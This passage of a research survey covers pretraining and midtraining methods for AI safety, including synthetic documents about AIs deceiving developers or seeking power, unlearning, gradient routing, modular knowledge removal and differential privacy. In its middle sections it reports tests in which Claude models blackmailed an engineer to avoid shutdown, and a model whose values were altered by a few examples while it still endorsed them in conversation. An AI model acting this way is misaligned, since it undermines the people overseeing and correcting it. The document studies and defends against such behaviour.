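| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless training on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
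| Optimised string added to the request | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model that saw only safe text was the least safe of the four.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the schedules differed in the amount of safety data as well as its timing. If the mixture stayed the same once safety data was introduced, the model that started on it 60% of the way through training received 40% as much as the model that started at the beginning. The model with the earliest start may therefore do best with SafeBeam simply because it had the most practice with the tag.

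The results for ordinary sampling are harder to explain this way, because models with less safety data did better. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general material first. That would be a reason to start fairly early, but not at the very beginning. The evidence for an exact starting point is weak, though. The researchers sampled each model's answers five times, which doesn't show how much the results would change if they pretrained the models again.

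Starting the work early did little harm to helpfulness. With ordinary sampling, models with an earlier start complied with slightly more harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more of these requests, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

### Does text about AI shape how a model behaves?

Developers often tell a chat model that it is an AI assistant. By then the model has learned from a great deal of text about AI, including stories about machines that deceive their makers. Tice and colleagues tested whether such text makes a model more likely to behave like those machines. They call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the model.

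The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 questions based on articles and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two choices. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. They asked every question in eight forms, with the choices in both orders.

For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, they also generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaves well and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents included news stories, research papers and film plots, and many explained why the AI rejected the alternative. They generated none for the 1,503 textbook questions, so those questions test whether what a model learns from the documents carries over to new situations.

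The researchers then compared four base models with 6.9 billion parameters. The table shows how often each chose the misaligned action:

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

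Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and the benefit carried over to the textbook questions. It was also less work, since the developer didn't have to find and remove existing text about AI.

The 45% is harder to interpret. Random choices would score 50%, and the model trained on ordinary text was also the most likely to favour an answer because of its position, so some of its misaligned choices may reflect confusion. But when the documents about bad behaviour came only at the end of training, the score on the article questions rose to 73.5%, which chance can't explain.

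### Is late training enough?

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good examples only in midtraining, or only in a short period of continued pretraining afterwards. The continued pretraining used a billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half repeated from midtraining. They call this the final 1% of base training, but a billion tokens out of about 551 billion is closer to 0.2%.

All the models then had the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The table gives misaligned choices on the article questions, along with the average score on seven tests of ability:

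| When the model saw the good examples | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training | Ability after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 49% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 45% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 47% |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 47% |

Post-training narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The model given examples throughout training had the lowest final score, but the model given them during continued pretraining scored within two points of that with an eleventh of the synthetic text. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, those two scored 9.3% and 9.4%, and the model without the examples scored 33.5%.

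Midtraining gave a worse final result than continued pretraining, although both used the same amount of synthetic text. One possible reason is that this text made up half of the continued pretraining data but only about 1% of the midtraining data.

Post-training also made the three models trained with good examples somewhat more misaligned than their base versions. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter, because their documents were about deception and seeking power, while the safety data in post-training was mostly about toxic or dangerous requests.

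Timing mattered more for the bad examples. A model trained on them throughout scored 26.9% after post-training, better than the 34.9% of the model trained without synthetic documents. This resembles the finding that text from a toxic forum made small models easier to detoxify. But when the bad examples came only in midtraining or later, the final score was worse, at about 45%.

The good examples lowered average ability scores by two to four points. The losses were uneven, and the score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74% in the model that saw the examples throughout training. Some of this may be chance, since a similar model trained on the same examples plus filtered text scored 84%. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary from run to run.

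A choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what an agent would do in a long task, and models of this size can't carry out such tasks. The post-training was simple too, with no reinforcement learning. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which had fuller post-training and was not trained on these documents, also scored 15.2% on the article questions. Good post-training may therefore achieve much of the same effect.

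### Do the effects last in larger models?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a more capable model, similar in size to its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same number of tokens of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

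On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than before. In tests based on conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the models acted as agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI safety may make the subject more prominent to the model, whatever the AI in the text does.

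Anthropic got better results with different documents. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test where an agent learns that it will be shut down and finds compromising information about the engineer responsible. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should think and behave, and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of this training targeted blackmail.

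Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. But their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only capability, so OpenAI's experiment was a harder test of whether the effect lasts. Anthropic has used the methods in its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, along with other changes to their safety training.

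The kind of document may also explain some of the difference. Anthropic's documents described the character of a particular model and gave reasons for its choices. Stories alone don't guarantee success, since Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion, and found it much less effective than documents about specific dangers. They suspect that their small models couldn't apply lessons from everyday stories to high-stakes decisions.

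Training on documents can also influence what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different specification (a written account of how a model should behave), and then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models generalised to different values.

This influence can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a game in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. When the fair crew and the cheapest crew differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

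The researchers next replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. So few examples could have this effect because they were the only ones that showed which motive to follow. But a developer can easily include a few such examples by accident. The altered model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

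Rules that appeared only in the documents also carried over weakly. When the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. In a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, compliance rose from 26% to 37%. Baines and colleagues ran most versions of the experiment only once, and an invented game may be a poor guide to how models treat real values.

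### Is midtraining better than fine-tuning on the same data?

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a base model safety and general reasoning together. They gave it 185,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary, with reference answers. For each prompt, the model wrote a structured document about the goal, the relevant facts and the possible consequences, followed by reasoning that led to an answer. The idea is that both kinds of prompt draw on the same knowledge. For example, a model that understands how people recover their own accounts can also recognise an attempt to break into someone else's.

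About 200 million tokens remained after a larger model filtered out poor answers. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had an attack success rate of 7.5% after midtraining on the reasoning and answers alone, compared with 22.8% after supervised fine-tuning on the same material.

That comparison probably overstates the advantage of midtraining. In another experiment in the paper, ordinary fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples that the base model had written gave a rate of 10.8%. The two stages are also similar in that both start from the same finished base model, although midtraining trains the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers and packs the examples together like pretraining text.

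The advantage was clearer when the later fine-tuning contained no safety examples. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen3-4B after different kinds of midtraining:

| Midtraining data | Half of fine-tuning data about safety | No safety data in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| Documents from Maini and colleagues | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| Documents from Tice and colleagues | 7.3% | 14.5% |
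| Safety and reasoning together | 5.5% | 7.6% |

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Leaving out safety prompts and rewards lowered the original model's safety by 13.2 points but the midtrained model's by only 1.4. Midtraining only on harmful prompts brought the attack success rate to zero but made the model refuse many harmless requests. A mixture with about a quarter harmful prompts worked best. Zhao and colleagues tested ordinary further training, which is a much weaker challenge than deliberate training by an attacker to make the model comply.

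Well-chosen fine-tuning can also change behaviour a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in their tests, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such examples. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked equally well, although the AI itself faced no temptation in those conversations.

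Even the last stage of training can have broad effects. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic situations led to improvements that extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. So if a model behaves badly, the developer has good reason to improve the post-training data before repeating any pretraining.

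### Can distillation make unlearning last?

A student model that learns only from an unlearned model's output has no direct access to the knowledge still hidden in the teacher's parameters.

Lee and colleagues first showed that a model trained to behave as if it lacks a capability can still retain much of it. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. But when they taught both models Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster. A new model with random parameters, trained to match the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

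In practice, a developer who wants to remove knowledge has no perfect teacher to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model and distilled the result into a new one. The student was consistently harder to retrain on the removed knowledge than the unlearned teacher, though a poorly unlearned teacher produced a less resistant student. In an arithmetic experiment, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After RMU, the teacher still had 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted skills, compared with 1.3% after a method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant to retraining than the other teacher's student.

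Starting the student from random parameters makes distillation expensive. A cheaper method, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

new parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random values

Suppose a parameter is 0.50, the random value is 0.20, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The new parameter is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. If α is 0, the parameter stays the same, and if α and β are both 1, the damaged copy starts completely at random. The developer then trains the copy to match the unlearned model until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted skills.

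More damage makes the unwanted skill harder to relearn, but the model takes longer to repair. In the language experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to compute, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. At its strongest, UNDO produced a model as resistant as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

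Needing fewer labels matters most when a developer has no filter that takes little compute, like the one O'Brien and colleagues built for hazardous biology. The small experiments differed from the biology problem in one important way, because Korean made up half of the language model's training text, while dangerous biology is a tiny part of the web.

On Gemma 2 2B, a more realistic model, UNDO made hazardous biology and cybersecurity harder to relearn, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Several other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the main problem was too little distillation to repair the model, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

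The method makes the most economic sense for a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one. The company can make the large model unlearn the dangerous subject before distilling it, for little more than the cost of distillation alone.

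## Can a model be designed so that unwanted parts can be taken out later?

Small models can be designed so that unwanted parts can be removed later. A developer who labels an unwanted subject before pretraining can confine most of what the model learns about it to known parameters, then delete those parameters. The resulting model performs much like one trained on filtered data, and one training run gives both a restricted and an unrestricted version. The largest test so far used models with up to 5 billion parameters and did not include post-training.

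### Routing a subject to its own parameters

In ordinary training, any document can change any parameter, so knowledge of viruses spreads through the whole network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, controlled which parameters each piece of text could change. Training calculates a gradient for every parameter, which shows how to adjust it to reduce the loss. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of these gradients, depending on the text:

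1. Label the text about the unwanted subject.
2. Add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
3. Train the model from scratch. Labelled text changes the new neurons normally, but it changes the original neurons in those layers only slightly, not at all, or even in reverse.
4. Delete the new neurons and train briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

Consider a toy model with one shared parameter, s, and one removable parameter, r. After the words "The protein shell of a virus is called a", the model gives "capsid" a score of s + r, and the correct score is 1. Both parameters start at 0, and each training step adds a tenth of the remaining error to every parameter it is allowed to change:

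change = 0.1 × (1 − s − r)

Ordinary training raises r and s equally until each reaches 0.5, so deleting r leaves half the score. With routing, training changes only r, which rises to 1 while s stays at 0, so deleting r removes the whole score.

Suppose the labelling missed one virology document, so that document can change both parameters. If r has reached 0.9, the error is 0.1, so s rises by 0.01. A model trained on filtered data has no r to reduce the error, so the same document would raise s by 0.1. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It is the main reason to prefer routing to filtering when some labels are wrong.

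Absorption can also extend to related words. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal activity. That position also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

They then tried to remove stories about forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed the subject better than filtering did. When they labelled all of them, the model trained on filtered data was the most resistant to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and more so when they routed more text.

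Cloud and colleagues got less encouraging results with a 700-million-parameter model. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "genome" and "influenza". Deleting the chosen neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on papers about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of ordinary training and retrained it on two of the biology papers. After this, the removal had a selective but modest effect, with perplexity about 20% above its original level on such papers and 3% above it on web text.

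### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The original method blocks gradients partway through the network, which distorts the training of earlier layers and still lets labelled text change some shared parameters. The new method first calculates all the gradients normally, then sets those of the shared parameters to zero. It treats text in three ways:

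| Label | Parameters used to predict the text | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Removable only |
| Clearly harmless | Shared only | Shared only |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Training on harmless text without the removable parameters prepares the model for their deletion.

Shilov and colleagues tested the method on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to remove the Spanish while deliberately leaving some of it unlabelled, and measured how much knowledge reached the shared parameters:

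leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from anything the filter misses.

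Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the vocabularies differ so much. Biology on Wikipedia was a harder test. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters and compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance, so a high figure is good for biology and bad for everything else:

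| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general knowledge because the computing saved on biology was used to train them on other articles. Masking carried a 5% penalty there (6% elsewhere in the paper). It removed the most biology but damaged the related sciences far more than the weak filter did. All three methods removed most of the biology by this measure, so a developer who needs a model that is good at medicine might reasonably choose the weak filter.

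Masking has a clearer advantage when the labels are poor. In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues simulated classifiers of varying quality. Masking removed Spanish better than filtering in nearly every case where the classifier missed some of it. They compared masking only with filters that drop whole documents, so the experiment doesn't show whether masking would beat the token filters that Rathi and Radford found more precise.

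To test resistance to relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text. The masked model took 350 steps to predict biology as well as the ordinary model, compared with 50 for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. The models trained on weakly and strictly filtered data took 325 and 350 steps, so masking was about as durable as filtering. All of these runs took less than 4% of the 9,689 steps used in pretraining.

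### Can one training run give two good models?

The developer deletes the removable parameters only at the end of training, and can keep a complete copy for approved users such as vaccine researchers. The complete copy is only useful to them if it is good at the restricted subject. In Shilov and colleagues' main Wikipedia experiment, the complete model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. Training on labelled biology text could change just 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, which left little room to learn the subject.

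The researchers got a better balance by enlarging the removable part and letting biology text change some shared parameters. The complete model then matched an ordinary one trained with 70% as much computing. After deletion, it matched one trained with 12% as much, compared with about 5% for data filtering. So a developer has to accept somewhat weaker removal to get a useful complete model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this idea. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each restricted subject. Training on text about a restricted subject always updates that subject's module, but updates the shared parameters only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). GRAM also switches on a random module during some of the training on general text, to make general performance depend less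 on which modules are active.

They measured performance with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means that a model predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The table gives results for children's stories, where the researchers tried to make four topics removable. MaxEnt is an unlearning method, and the adapters are small sets of extra weights added to a model that had never seen those topics:

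| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five separate models) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering, using one training run instead of five. The ratios for removed topics look high because most of what helps a model predict a story about aliens also appears in stories about other topics. MaxEnt kept general performance high, but retraining reversed nearly all of its effect.

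Roland and colleagues then trained models on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the text. At 800 million parameters, GRAM again performed about as well as filtering. When they deleted a module, the loss rose mainly on specialist words such as "viral" and "fission" and hardly at all on ordinary ones.

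Each of the four modules can be on or off, which gives 16 versions of the model. The model did as well on virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on. Adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once. But at 800 million parameters, they did about as well as GRAM when the labels were accurate and only one adapter was on at a time. Adapters may be the simpler choice for a developer who has good labels and only one subject to restrict.

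GRAM did much better than filtering and adapters when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed a random half of the labels from the data for 400-million-parameter models. With the modules deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a dangerous method described in everyday language, and Roland and colleagues list this kind of error among the open questions.

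### Does the separation hold in larger models?

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger restricted models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, and GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size. The larger restricted models still did better on those subjects than the smaller ones, so a compute ratio that falls with size doesn't mean that absolute performance falls too.

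Larger models also recovered less when the researchers retrained them on the removed subjects. But the researchers used the same 0.5 million tokens per subject for every model, which is a smaller share of a larger model's training data. An attacker could use much more text, as O'Brien and colleagues did against their filtered models.

The results for the two largest sizes come from a single run each. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, the 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly half as many as one of Sam and colleagues' runs, which trained a smaller model on more text. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the GRAM results as preliminary and says the method has not been tested at frontier scale. The company has not used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

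### Removable experts

A developer can also keep subjects apart by giving each one its own expert, a block of the network that learns from a single dataset. *FlexOlmo* (2025) is designed for organisations that can't share their data. Each organisation trains an expert on its own computers, and the developer combines the experts into one model. If the right to use a dataset expires, the developer can remove the expert trained on it without retraining the rest. The developer could also switch on an expert trained on toxic text for research into detecting toxicity, and leave it off in a public chatbot.

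Separate experts work badly if each has to learn the basics of language from a small dataset. Roland and colleagues tested DEMix, an earlier design without a large shared block, on the children's stories. Its compute ratio was only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was meant to keep. Giving every source its own expert is also impractical with millions of sources.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by letting sources share neurons in different combinations. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and treated each article as a separate source. Each layer has 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. The article's title determines a random set of 100 from the pool, which are active only when the model trains on that article. Two articles share,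 on average, only about one of these neurons:

100 × (100 ÷ 8,000) = 1.25

Training on other articles constantly changes the shared neurons, which are always active, so the model learns a fact found in only one article faster in that article's own set of neurons. Once that set predicts the fact well, little error remains to train the shared neurons on it, much as in absorption. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the shared neurons.

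To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues switched off its set and used the set of the most similar article instead. The model lost facts found only in the removed article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere, closely matching a model retrained without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at a similar rate. Ghosal and colleagues also removed the Harry Potter books and then fine-tuned the model on part of them. It relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them, whereas fine-tuning reversed ordinary unlearning within 10 steps.

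Switching off a set leaves its weights in the model, so anyone who has the weights and knows the title could switch it on again. A developer can erase the neurons permanently, but other articles use them too. At these settings, erasing the sets for 100 articles would destroy about 72% of the pool (1 − 0.9875¹⁰⁰). The design therefore seems better suited to a company that runs its own model than to one that releases the weights and expects many removal requests.

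### Keeping text outside the model

A developer can also leave sensitive text out of the parameters and let the model consult it when it writes. *SILO Language Models* (2023) trained the parameters only on text with low legal risk, such as text under permissive licences, and put higher-risk text in a separate store. As the model writes, it looks up similar passages in the store and combines their next words with its own predictions:

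P(word) = λ × P(word, from the store) + (1 − λ) × P(word, from the model)

Suppose λ is 0.3, the passages in the store give a word a probability of 0.8, and the model gives it 0.1. The combined probability is 0.31. If the developer deletes those passages and nothing else in the store supports the word, the combined probability falls to 0.07.

Deleting text from the store is the cleanest form of removal described here, because the model's parameters never learned from that text. Without the store, the model in *SILO Language Models* did poorly on subjects unlike its training text. Adding the store closed much of the gap with a conventionally trained model and sometimes put the SILO model ahead. Limiting a store of dangerous papers to approved users wouldn't stop other people from supplying the same papers in a prompt. Filtered models have the same weakness, and models with deleted modules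 probably do too.

### What has to be settled before training?

All these designs except text stores require the developer to decide before pretraining starts what might need to be removed. If a new danger is discovered later and its text was never routed to a separate part, the developer has to use ordinary unlearning or train again. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) reduces the need for labels by automatically grouping the training text by meaning and splitting the parameters into separate blocks. But these groups might not match the subject someone later wants to remove. Ghosal and colleagues likewise consider it an open problem to handle removal requests that don't fit their predefined sources.

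Some knowledge may be impossible to separate cleanly. Making a weapon from a virus requires a lot of general biology, which a developer would usually want in the shared parameters. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could still allow a better compromise than filtering, by isolating a narrower set of abilities. Shilov and colleagues found a 38% penalty in related sciences, which suggests that this compromise can considerably weaken abilities the developer wants to keep.

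Besides giving approved users access, keeping the unrestricted version could help a developer monitor when the model uses dangerous knowledge. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post, points out that activity in the relevant module would be a warning sign. However, the unrestricted weights could be stolen, a risk that a developer avoids by training only on filtered data.

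Post-training could weaken the separation too. A developer would probably want to teach every version to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but this training might move restricted knowledge into the shared parameters or make those parameters depend on the modules. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the separation, and Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for their design.

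## Which approach works for privacy, bias and harms that post-training itself causes?

Developers can best prevent leaks of memorised text during pretraining, because they have no reliable way to delete a document from a finished model. Social bias also starts in pretraining, but filters meant to remove abuse from the training data have made models worse at writing about minorities. Flattery of users, reward hacking and emergent misalignment arise mainly in post-training, so clean pretraining data can't rule them out. The most useful remedies for these problems are applied late in development and take few resources.

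### How can developers stop a model from memorising text?

The easiest precaution is to remove duplicates from the training data. Each copy of a passage trains the model to produce the same words, so a model is more likely to reproduce a passage that appears a hundred times than one that appears once. But deduplication may miss a famous paragraph quoted in thousands of otherwise different reviews and essays, and a model can sometimes memorise an unusual string, such as a phone number, from very few copies.

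Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on memorisation. It compares two training runs that differ only in whether they include a particular piece of text. For any outcome, such as the model reciting a certain account number:

P(outcome, with the text) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome, without the text) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Google trained VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion parameters, this way from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report an ε of 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose a model trained without a customer's bank statement has a one-in-a-million chance of producing her account number. Since e² is about 7.4, adding one training sequence that contains the statement can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million.

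To get this guarantee, the developer shrinks any sequence's gradient that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the sum of the batch's gradients. The noise hides a detail from one sequence but not a pattern that appears in thousands. The method needs enormous batches. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, which comes to about 5.3 × 10¹³ tokens, or four passes through the data. Training took 3.2 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule, about 50 times as many as one of Sam and colleagues' runs, even though that run trained a larger model.

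Sinha and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving each model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some passages, while VaultGemma reproduced none.

The loss of ability was large. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, also had the models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real article on Wikipedia. The last row of the table gives their results, and the others come from Sinha and colleagues:

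| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the right ending for a passage | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims in science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it can't have been trained on these science articles, which Wikipedia's editors wrote later. VaultGemma probably was trained on them, yet the claims it generated were hardly more accurate than GPT-2's. Other differences between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may explain part of the gap between those two models.

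The noise that keeps a model from learning private details also keeps it from learning rare public facts. When Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts with an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times. That experiment probably exaggerates the problem, since noise does less damage in batches as large as VaultGemma's.

VaultGemma's guarantee also weakens when text repeats. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. Under the standard bound, the factor for seven copies is e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, which gives no protection in practice. Developers who use differential privacy still need to remove duplicates.

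Training only on licensed or public-domain text deals with copyright but not with privacy, because an openly licensed page can still contain someone's address. The model may also recite licensed text without the credit that many licences require. It also has less text to learn from, so *SILO Language Models* paired its model with a separate store of other text.

### Why does exact deletion mean retraining?

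If someone asks a developer to delete her data from a finished model, the developer can't simply subtract the effect of her document, because every later update started from parameters that the document had already changed.

Subtracting the change a document made to a model may not undo the document's effect. For example, a model might have one parameter that starts at 0, and each document might move it halfway towards a target. Document A has a target of 1 and moves the parameter to 0.5. Document B has a target of 3 and then moves it to 1.75. Subtracting A's change of 0.5 leaves 1.25, but training on B alone would have given 1.5. In a real model, one document slightly alters billions of parameters and every update that follows, and nobody can trace all these effects.

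A developer who saved copies of the model during training can remove a document by repeating only the training that came after it. That is half the run on average if the document was at a random point in the data. With 100 such documents, the earliest comes about 1% of the way through on average, so the developer has to repeat nearly everything. Removable experts and text stores limit the work to one part of the system, but the developer must choose such a design before training.

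The alternatives, such as unlearning, hide text more reliably than they delete it. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised copyrighted books that a company's safeguards had blocked.

For most developers, the practical course is to remove duplicates and personal data before training, use an output filter to block text that people later complain about, and leave that text out of the next model's training data. Korbak and colleagues' small models leaked less personal data when trained from the start to avoid it.

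Differential privacy may be more useful for fine-tuning on sensitive records, where it reduces performance less. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on new articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy and 33.8% were correct with it, at an ε of 16. But private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data and doesn't remove what the model memorised in pretraining.

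### Should developers correct bias in the pretrained model or later?

Early studies disagreed about whether reducing bias in a pretrained model still helps after the model is fine-tuned for a task. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reported that a correction made before fine-tuning carried over to later tasks. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that it may not help. Choosing the fine-tuning data carefully was more promising, although simply changing how often certain words appeared together in that data was ineffective.

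*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) tested five methods for debiasing pretrained models, including one that trains the model on extra sentences with words such as "he" and "she" swapped. Debiasing tended to make the models worse at predicting text.

Most of this early work used models like BERT, which fill in missing words and need fine-tuning for each task. People usually give today's models a prompt instead. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested whether bias survives that step. They used sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The mechanic phoned the nurse because she was late", and asked who the pronoun meant. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated:

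bias = share of "he" sentences where the model picks the occupation − share of "she" sentences where it does

If a model picks the nurse in 20% of the "he" sentences and 60% of the "she" sentences, its bias for nurses is −40 points. In all four models, bias in the raw next-word predictions had a correlation of at least 0.94 with bias after prompting, where 1 is perfect. For two of them, Mistral and Falcon, the correlation between the base model's bias and that of its instruction-tuned version was above 0.98. None of the prompts meant to reduce bias did so consistently.

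A high correlation means the same occupations remain biased in the same direction, but the bias can still shrink. For Llama 3 70B, the average size of the bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points when the researchers asked a direct question.

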